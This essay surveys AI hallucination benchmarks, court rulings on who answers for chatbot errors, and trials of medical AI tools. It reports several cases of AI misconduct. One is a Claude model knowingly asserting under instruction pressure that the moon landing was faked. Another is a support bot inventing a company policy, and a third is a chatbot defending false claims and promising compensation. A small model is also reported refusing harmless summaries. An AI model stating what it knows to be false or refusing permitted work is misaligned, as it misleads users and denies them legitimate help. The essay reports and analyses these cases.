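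Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists the honesty standards that Anthropic assesses under the constitution. One is that the model should assert only what it believes to be true. Another is calibration, which the summary describes as "expressing appropriate uncertainty; not guessing when confidence is low".

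A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour, though. On the MASK test, Anthropic establishes what a model believes, then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Claude Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. When the instructions for a conversation steered it that way, it would write that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but seemed to do little harm. Better calibration would not prevent such a statement, because the model had already identified the claim as false.

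### How often models answer when they should not

The Apple model that Pandey and colleagues audited is very small by current standards, with roughly 3 billion parameters. They asked it 110 questions that each contained a false premise, such as the existence of something that does not exist. They counted both declining to answer and challenging the premise as abstention. The model abstained on 30.9% of the questions and invented an answer with high stated confidence to the other 69.1%. With so few questions, the true rate of invention could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 77%.

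They also asked 150 questions that did have answers, and the model wrongly refused only one (0.7%). The model failed to recognize when it should refuse, but it did not refuse too much in general, at least when answering questions.

Three other small models did much better on the false-premise questions. Google's Gemma invented answers to 26.4% of them, Meta's Llama to 12.7% and Mistral's Ministral to 7.3%. Pandey and colleagues tested these three through an online service and the Apple model on a laptop, which may explain some of the difference. They also did not record which version of Apple's model they tested, so an update may have changed its behaviour since.

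The largest models do better, but their developers use different tests, so the results can't be used to rank them. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time in Anthropic's tests of April 2026, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The honesty section of Anthropic's September card lists no such test for the newer Mythos 5.1, so it may do better or worse.

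For factual questions, Anthropic used AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics in which the model cannot search the web. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule, with a threshold of 0.5, but the test's instructions do not necessarily state the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error.

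Models that behave very differently can get the same net score of 0.57. One could answer 57% of the questions correctly and abstain on the rest, while another could never abstain and get 21.5% wrong. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. With a penalty of one point per error, the two effects nearly cancelled out. With a penalty of 3 points, Mythos 5 would have been clearly further ahead. Someone who asks about a medicine would probably prefer the higher penalty.

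OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from real conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error, and how often it repeated the reported one. It found that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates on them are much higher than in everyday use. The choice of conversations may also favour newer models somewhat, since older models had failed on all of them.

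Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring abstention. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Progress on this matters for false premises because users have more reason to trust an answer they think came from a fresh search.

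These figures for the largest models all come from the developers' own tests. They suggest that models have become better at admitting what they don't know, though not steadily, since Mythos 5.1 abstains less than the model it replaced.

### What abstention costs

The obvious objection to this view is that people would lose useful answers, since a model that abstains from everything makes no errors but helps nobody. The audit of the Apple model makes it possible to count the lost answers.

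Pandey and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model answered each question five times and abstained if the answers did not agree well enough. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut confident inventions from 75.0% to 2.6%. They tried it on 103 ordinary factual questions too. Their percentages imply the following counts.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 44 | 59 | 0 |
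| With the check | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The check removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm in itself, the check does more good than harm whenever a wrong answer does at least 0.4 times as much damage as a right one does good. That is surely true for questions about combining drugs but may not be for a pub quiz, and a system that answers only 28% of questions would probably lose its users to one that answers more. The check also takes five times as much computing, which drains a phone's battery, although developers could reserve it for questions where an error would be dangerous.

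This weak model got most of the questions wrong to begin with, and a model that knows more has fewer questions to abstain from. But abstaining has a drawback for larger models too. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, on a test in several languages, Claude Mythos Preview marked itself unsure on 55.2% of the questions and was wrong on 12.1%. If the remaining answers were all right, it was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it attempted.

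Some refusals have no benefit. The Apple model refused to summarize 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news stories. The other three small models refused none, and they were also much better at rejecting false premises. So a developer can reduce invented answers without making a model refuse more in general, and a model that refuses often may still accept false premises.

The effect of the proposed rule depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In the earlier example of a symptom that is dangerous for one person in a hundred, a model that tells everyone "this is probably nothing serious" can be 99% confident, well above a threshold of 0.75 or even 0.9. Under the rule, it should abstain only if the harm of an error is more than 99 times the benefit of a right answer. The harm of an untreated blood clot may well be more than 99 times the benefit of avoiding a trip to the doctor.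 Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the users.

A model can also hedge, leave out the details it is unsure of, or ask a question instead of simply answering or abstaining. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a correct and honest answer about Kalai's birthday. Hedges preserve more useful information than abstaining does, but they protect people only if people heed them.

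### Errors made with confidence

Scoring rules can make a model act on its confidence, but they help little if that confidence is wrong. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answer to every question in a set but is right on only 60% of them. With a threshold of 0.75, it will answer every question, and its average score will be −0.6. A model can also become less uncertain during a conversation after it makes an error and builds on it.

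The Apple model had an extreme form of this problem. Pandey and colleagues found that its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. They also found that it gave confident wrong answers to 67.9% of about 2,900 questions. Telling it to answer only when it was more than 90% confident would have changed almost nothing.

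The five-answer check, however, worked much better than stated confidence on the same model, because many of the errors were guesses that changed from one attempt to the next. The check can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, which is presumably why five wrong answers got through in the test on factual questions. A common misconception that the model learned from its training text would probably get through too.

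The bromide case shows a different limit, because no confidence threshold would have stopped the answer. "Bromide can replace chloride" is true in much of chemistry, and a well-calibrated model would be right to be confident about it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out errors that depend on something missing from both the question and the answer, such as when a person asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Asking the man what he wanted the substitute for might have prevented the bromide answer.

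## The view that users must check, and the view that suppliers must answer

Only the man in Seattle knew that he planned to eat the bromide. If the answer he read was simply that bromide can replace chloride, his plan made it dangerous. That is a good reason to expect people to check a claim before they act on it. Others think the supplier should answer for the error. A supplier is any company that offers an AI system to users, whether it built the model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or only added a customer service chatbot to its website. Courts have supported both views. They have fined lawyers for trusting ChatGPT and held companies liable for their chatbots' errors.

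### The case for checking by the user

Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may be about to take them, or may be writing a detective novel. Only that person knows which, so only they can judge how carefully to check the answer.

Users can't count on finding an error-free system, either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before they answer. In April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool. The court said that errors remain a risk even with products from companies that lawyers trust, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

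Suppliers ask users to check. OpenAI's terms of use tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as "a sole source of truth". Google says of the AI summaries in its search results that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Anyone who followed this advice would look for a second source before acting.

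Professionals had a duty to check long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that, to the best of their belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis.

### Mata v. Avianca

This duty became famous through a lawsuit that Roberto Mata brought against the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

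*Mata v. Avianca*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, recounts that the lawyer Steven Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline to sue. When he then asked for supporting cases, ChatGPT generated several that did not exist. Schwartz cited them in a document that a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed under penalty of perjury after reading it for style and grammar. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases.

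Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He testified that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

If his account is true, he checked the cases under the false premise that ChatGPT could only find cases, not invent them, so a case he couldn't locate seemed obscure instead of fake. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it "does indeed exist", though he gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked. The text of *Varghese* itself contained warning signs, since it began with a claim over one person's death and turned into another person's complaint about an overbooked flight.

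Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. He rejected part of Schwartz's account and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. In June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm. Much of Castel's criticism was about what the lawyers did after the first warning. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

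### Invented citations since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States.

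The database includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. In 885 of the American entries, the person had no lawyer, and courts often let these people off with a warning. Vaquill found 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, and the database marks only 116 of them as having led to a professional sanction. In 158, the court ordered a payment, with a median of $3,000. An error rate can't be calculated from the database because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or went unchallenged. Some of the growth in entries may be due to judges learning what to look for.

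Some penalties have become severe. In February 2026 a New York judge ended a trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, by ruling against a defendant because its lawyer had repeatedly filed fake citations. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). In June a federal appeals court fined each of the lawyers in another case $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest sum Vaquill found was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case.

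Many of these people did something that felt like checking. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist. A lawyer in Louisiana learned from his clerk that a draft contained invented quotations. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result unread, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) describes a man without a lawyer who consulted four AI platforms and still filed four fabricated citations.

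Other lawyers left the checking to colleagues. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner at an Illinois firm who used ChatGPT and expected other partners to review her work. The lead lawyer didn't think checking the cases was part of his final review. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm and the partner to pay a combined $60,000.

The harm can fall on people who never used the AI system. In *Flycatcher* the client lost the case. Charlotin also lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist.

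### The case for making the supplier answer

The supplier decides how confident its system sounds and can test it on thousands of questions, while a user sees one answer at a time. The supplier also earns more when people rely on the answers. In *Google liable for hallucinations*, Gary Marcus (2026), a scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote "You can't have it both ways" of companies that boast about their machines' intelligence and then blame users for believing them.

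A supplier can also correct an error once for everybody. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 customers a false answer about refunds. If each customer checks it for five minutes, that takes more than 800 hours in total. An employee could compare the answer with the shop's policy in a few minutes.

Checking can be harder for users than suppliers imply. An analysis by the start-up Oumi, cited by The Decoder, found that Google's AI summaries were right 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. A user who followed the links would often have failed to confirm a true answer, and might reasonably have stopped checking.

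### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which contradicted the chatbot by ruling out reductions after the trip.

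Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for C$845.38. Moffatt had also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee on the call had mentioned when passengers must apply. Moffatt applied for a refund on 17 November, but the airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

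Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The wording is his, although later accounts sometimes attribute the claim to the airline. He called the argument "remarkable". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything customers read there.

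The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. This is the more debatable part of his reasoning, because the correct rule was one click away. But a customer who clicked would have found that the page contradicted the chatbot, with nothing to show which was right.

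Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to C$1,640.36, ten dollars more than the total he used, so Moffatt may have been due slightly more.)

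The false rule may have been text that an employee wrote, although people often cite the case as one about AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In April 2025 an AI support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, told a developer about a new policy that limited each subscription to one device. The bot had invented the policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the claim spread on the forums Reddit and Hacker News before Michael Truell, a co-founder, corrected it. Users could not have found the error through research outside the company, because only Cursor knew its own rules.

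### Rulings on chatbots and search summaries

In 2026 German courts extended the supplier's responsibility. A cosmetic medicine company's chatbot had falsely described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court allowed a further appeal.

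On 28 May a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had associated two publishing companies with scams by confusing them with other firms. One began, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices." None of the pages cited in the summaries made that connection, so the court treated the claims as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a claim does not usually excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if people generally thought it unreliable.

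The dispute also shows how a supplier can correct an error for everyone. The judgment, LG München I (2026), notes that later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The ruling is a temporary injunction, which Google is contesting, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). The injunction protects the businesses described in the summaries and does not decide what Google would owe a reader who acted on a false summary.

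A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025, when it ruled against a user named Liang. He had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot generated replies that defended the information, promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he take his claim to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

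CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court held that the promise did not bind the company and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. The court found that the company had given prominent warnings and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, that reviewing every answer on every subject was not technically feasible, and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. It also said that suppliers of health services would have to meet higher standards, so the ruling would not necessarily protect a company in a case like Bowen Wan's or Scott Winters's.

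A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was partly at fault.

### Why both lines of cases can be right

A lawyer who trusts ChatGPT may have to pay a fine, while a customer who trusts an airline's chatbot may receive compensation. These outcomes are compatible because the lawyer can check the chatbot's claims much more easily. A customer has no better source for Air Canada's refund policy than Air Canada, but anybody can look up a legal citation. In a New York case in April 2026, a judge wrote that a manual check "would have instantly shown" that each of a lawyer's fabricated citations was fake or inaccurate, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by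 Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

In both lines of cases, the responsible party had passed on a claim that it was well placed to check. Schwartz was a user of ChatGPT, but he also supplied false claims to the court under a lawyer's signature, much as Air Canada gave Moffatt a false rule under its own name. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) similarly concludes that responsibility seems to depend on how organizations and professionals verify AI output, and not only on whether anyone disclosed that it might be wrong.

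Neither line of cases settles what the developer of a general-purpose chatbot owes its users. The judge in *Mata* was deciding whether to punish the lawyers, not whether OpenAI had wronged them. OpenAI could perhaps have checked ChatGPT's citations against a database of real cases, but Schwartz would still have had his own duty to the court.

### What a check would have cost

Both views depend on a factual question: could the party they hold responsible have detected the error at a reasonable cost? Roughly, a check is worth making when

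cost of the check < chance that the claim is false × chance that the check reveals it × loss if nobody notices

Suppose that one in a hundred of a lawyer's AI-generated citations is fake, that looking up a citation always reveals whether it is fake, and that each undetected fake costs the lawyer $3,000. Checking each citation is then worth up to $30, and a search on a free website takes a minute or two.

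| Case | What the user could check | What the supplier could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata | Whether each case exists, on a free website | The same, against a database of cases | Lawyers and their firm fined |
| Moffatt | One page of the airline's site against another | The chatbot's replies against its own policy | Airline paid |
| Cursor | Nothing outside the company | The bot's replies against its own policy | Company corrected the claim |
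| Munich | The linked pages | Its summary against the linked pages | Injunction against Google, which is contesting it |
| Hangzhou | The university's own information | Every answer, on any subject | User lost |

In the first three rows, somebody had a quick and reliable way to check, but the last two rows are harder. The Munich court thought that Google could at least compare its summaries with the pages they drew on, while the Hangzhou court thought that checking every answer was impossible. The courts were considering different products, but software that compares answers with sources would make checking easier in both cases. If that software became accurate and easy to run, the Hangzhou court's reasoning would be much weaker.

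Medical advice is harder still, because the user knows how much is at stake but the supplier is better placed to know how often such answers are wrong. The examination Winters needed would have been worth the trouble even if there had been only a small chance that his diagnosis was wrong, but the messages in his complaint gave him little reason to doubt it. OpenAI could not examine him, though its software could perhaps have recognized that a man who kept reporting dizzy spells needed a doctor. Tests of the system could show whether it could have done so reliably without sending huge numbers of healthy people to hospital, and OpenAI is in the best position to run them.

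## The view that AI advice does more good than harm

Some people think that AI advice helps far more people than it hurts, and that this is easy to miss because lawsuits and news reports cover only the injuries. Similarly, if OpenAI tested only how often ChatGPT falsely reassures people like Winters, it would learn nothing about the people ChatGPT correctly sends to hospital. Supporters of this view compare the advice with what people might do without it, such as searching the web, guessing or getting no help at all, which also causes harm.

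OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar argument about the Winters lawsuit when he warned against keeping people from "powerful new tools". Medical researchers who are hopeful about AI often start from the shortage of doctors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. Rich countries lack specialists too. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues report that about 60% of Americans with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart disease that can kill young adults without warning, have no diagnosis. They write that language models "could improve access to specific care by assisting generalists". Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), likewise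 see potential for AI to "widen access to reliable health information".

These researchers describe potential benefits, and they mostly studied AI that helps clinicians. Whether chatbots do the public more good than harm is a separate question.

Harm that AI prevents is hard to see. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits an AI tool that checks her work with helping her recognize a possible heart defect, "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. This is one person's account, and another clinician might have found the defect later. But if Njeri is right, the tool's benefit gave nobody a reason to sue, and its only trace is that a child takes heart medicine.

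### Net benefit and individual injury

The net effect of AI advice can be written as

net effect = harm averted − harm caused

AI advice averts harm that people would have suffered without it, and causes harm that they would otherwise have escaped. Both depend on what people would have done without the AI, so the same advice can, on balance, help people who would have guessed and harm those who would have phoned a doctor.

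Suppose 100,000 people with the same symptom use a chatbot. The numbers below are invented.

| | Harmed with the chatbot | Unharmed with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been harmed without it | 600 | 400 |
| Would have been unharmed without it | 100 | 98,900 |

The chatbot reduces the number of people harmed from 1,000 to 700, but those 700 include 100 people it injured who would otherwise have been fine. Their injuries are no less severe because the chatbot helped others.

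Case reports and randomized trials reveal different parts of this table. Reporters and lawyers can find people among the 700 who came to harm, but they will struggle to tell the 100 from the 600 and have almost no way to find the 400. A trial that gives the chatbot to a random half of the participants can estimate the difference between 1,000 and 700, but it cannot show whether the chatbot saved 400 people and injured 100, or saved 300 and injured nobody.

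A positive net effect compared with having no chatbot also doesn't mean that the supplier has done enough, because a safer chatbot may be possible. If a cheap change would prevent 80 of the 100 injuries without losing any of the benefit, the supplier should make it.

### Voice assistants in 2018

In an early study, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore (2018) counted potential harms to people who sought medical advice from Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. The study had no comparison group. Because these voice assistants were not language-model chatbots, the results are not a guide to current error rates.

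The 54 participants, most of whom had little or no experience with such assistants, received written problems about medicines and emergencies. They had up to five minutes per problem to find out what to do. Nobody carried out the chosen actions, but an internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each could have done, including if the person repeated it over time.

Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of these actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, and 27 (16%) could have been fatal. One participant asked Siri how many drinks they could have while taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then. Another asked Alexa to define ginseng and then Coumadin, a blood thinner. Both definitions were reasonable, but the participant inferred that the two were safe to take together. The judges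 rated this as potentially fatal.

The results for each assistant illustrate the trouble with counting only harms. The study's percentages imply these counts:

| Assistant | Tasks | No action chosen | Correct or harmless action | Potentially harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 73 | 27 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 37 | 20 |
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 9 | 2 |

Alexa led to the fewest potentially harmful actions because it rarely led to any action. Siri led to the largest number of both harmful and harmless actions. Which assistant was safer depends on what people do after Alexa fails. If they call a pharmacist, failure may be the best result, but if they guess, they could do as much harm as Siri's users. Since nobody attempted the tasks without an assistant, we can't tell from the 29% figure whether the assistants made decisions better or worse.

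Bickmore also analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail and blamed the user alone for 20, the assistant alone for 13 and both for 11. The most common problem was that the user left out part of the scenario and then acted on a correct answer to the incomplete question.

### A trial with the general public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with a comparison group. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios describing symptoms they might notice at home. Most participants did two of the ten scenarios. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

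Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the list.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups, each of which gave 600 responses. Three groups used a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

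| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times as high as for people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

People were worse at naming a relevant condition with a chatbot than with their usual sources. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users did, about 47% of the control group did. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people judged the level of care they needed, which matters more for their safety. About 43% of all responses on the level of care were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

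The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the full scenario, but a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations where people described the scenario in their own words. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later.

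An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, since fewer than 34.5% of people put one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions people wrote down, 39% were on the list, which is barely better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

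Some errors came from the models. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial doesn't show that these models helped the public more than a web search would have, or that they led to worse choices of care. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the participants weren't ill or frightened. The models are also old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it's unclear whether the people using them will do better.

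Even the old models could have helped people more than they did. If GPT-4o's users had done as well as GPT-4o alone, they would have chosen the right level of care about 65% of the time, much more often than the control group did, though more than a third of their choices would still have been wrong.

Developers could look for such improvements by having one language model play the patient and another give advice, which is cheaper than recruiting people. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their results on each scenario did not predict how well people would do on it. A company that relied on such a test could release a chatbot wrongly believing that it helps users.

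### Cardiologists with an AI assistant

Specialists should be better at deciding what information to give an AI system and which of its claims to doubt. O'Sullivan and colleagues tested this with the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an experimental system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each patient, and the researchers randomly gave one of the two access to AMIE. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the assessments without knowing which had involved AMIE.

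They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments (14 of 107) and 24.3% of the unassisted ones (26 of 107). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. Overall, the specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

AMIE achieved this even though the cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases, or seven of the 107. In one case, AMIE described a heart abnormality that did not appear in the patient's imaging reports, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE concluded that two measurements of the heart's pumping strength were contradictory and that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient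 had been treated between the two tests.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify hallucinations "most often". The 6.5% figure can't establish this, because it includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. The lower error rate in the finished assessments is better evidence that oversight worked, since a hallucination that misled a cardiologist could have counted as an error there. AMIE's contributions seem to have prevented more errors than they introduced.

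The trial used past records, so the assessments affected nobody's treatment, and the researchers did not measure anyone's health. Several of them worked for Google. The judges came from the Stanford centre where the team had developed AMIE's instructions, though none of the judges had worked on them. The researchers do not consider language models ready for safe use in live care, and think it is too early to let them work without a doctor's oversight.

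### AI support in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, the tool that Njeri used, was already checking the care of real patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a warning if the signal is red, but still makes the decision.

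In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

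OpenAI supplied the model for this study, paid for the research, chose the doctors who reviewed the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. Those doctors did not know which clinicians had used the model, which gives some protection against bias, but they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial at Penda that mainly measured patients' health. When announcing the trial, its sponsor, the health organization PATH, said it hoped the tool would reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits (PATH (2025)). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in designing the trial, analysing the results or deciding to publish them. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

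The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and dying. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

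The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that expert reviewers again found better decisions among clinicians with the tool, who were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The title states this finding, but the trial's main outcome was the patients' health, which did not measurably change.

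The two findings are compatible. The percentages in the earlier study imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. Most errors must therefore not have caused a treatment failure in that time. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, is a mistake, but most people who take one recover. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, 13% fewer errors would reduce the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial was designed to detect a fall to 1%, so it could easily have missed such a small reduction.

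The tool also can't help if clinicians ignore it. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red warnings. They rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the advice. The panel thought 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. In at least 439 of these, by the panel's counts, clinicians had rejected good advice or followed only part of it.

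In the earlier study, Penda coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Before that, treatment errors had fallen by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be another reason patients' health did not measurably improve.

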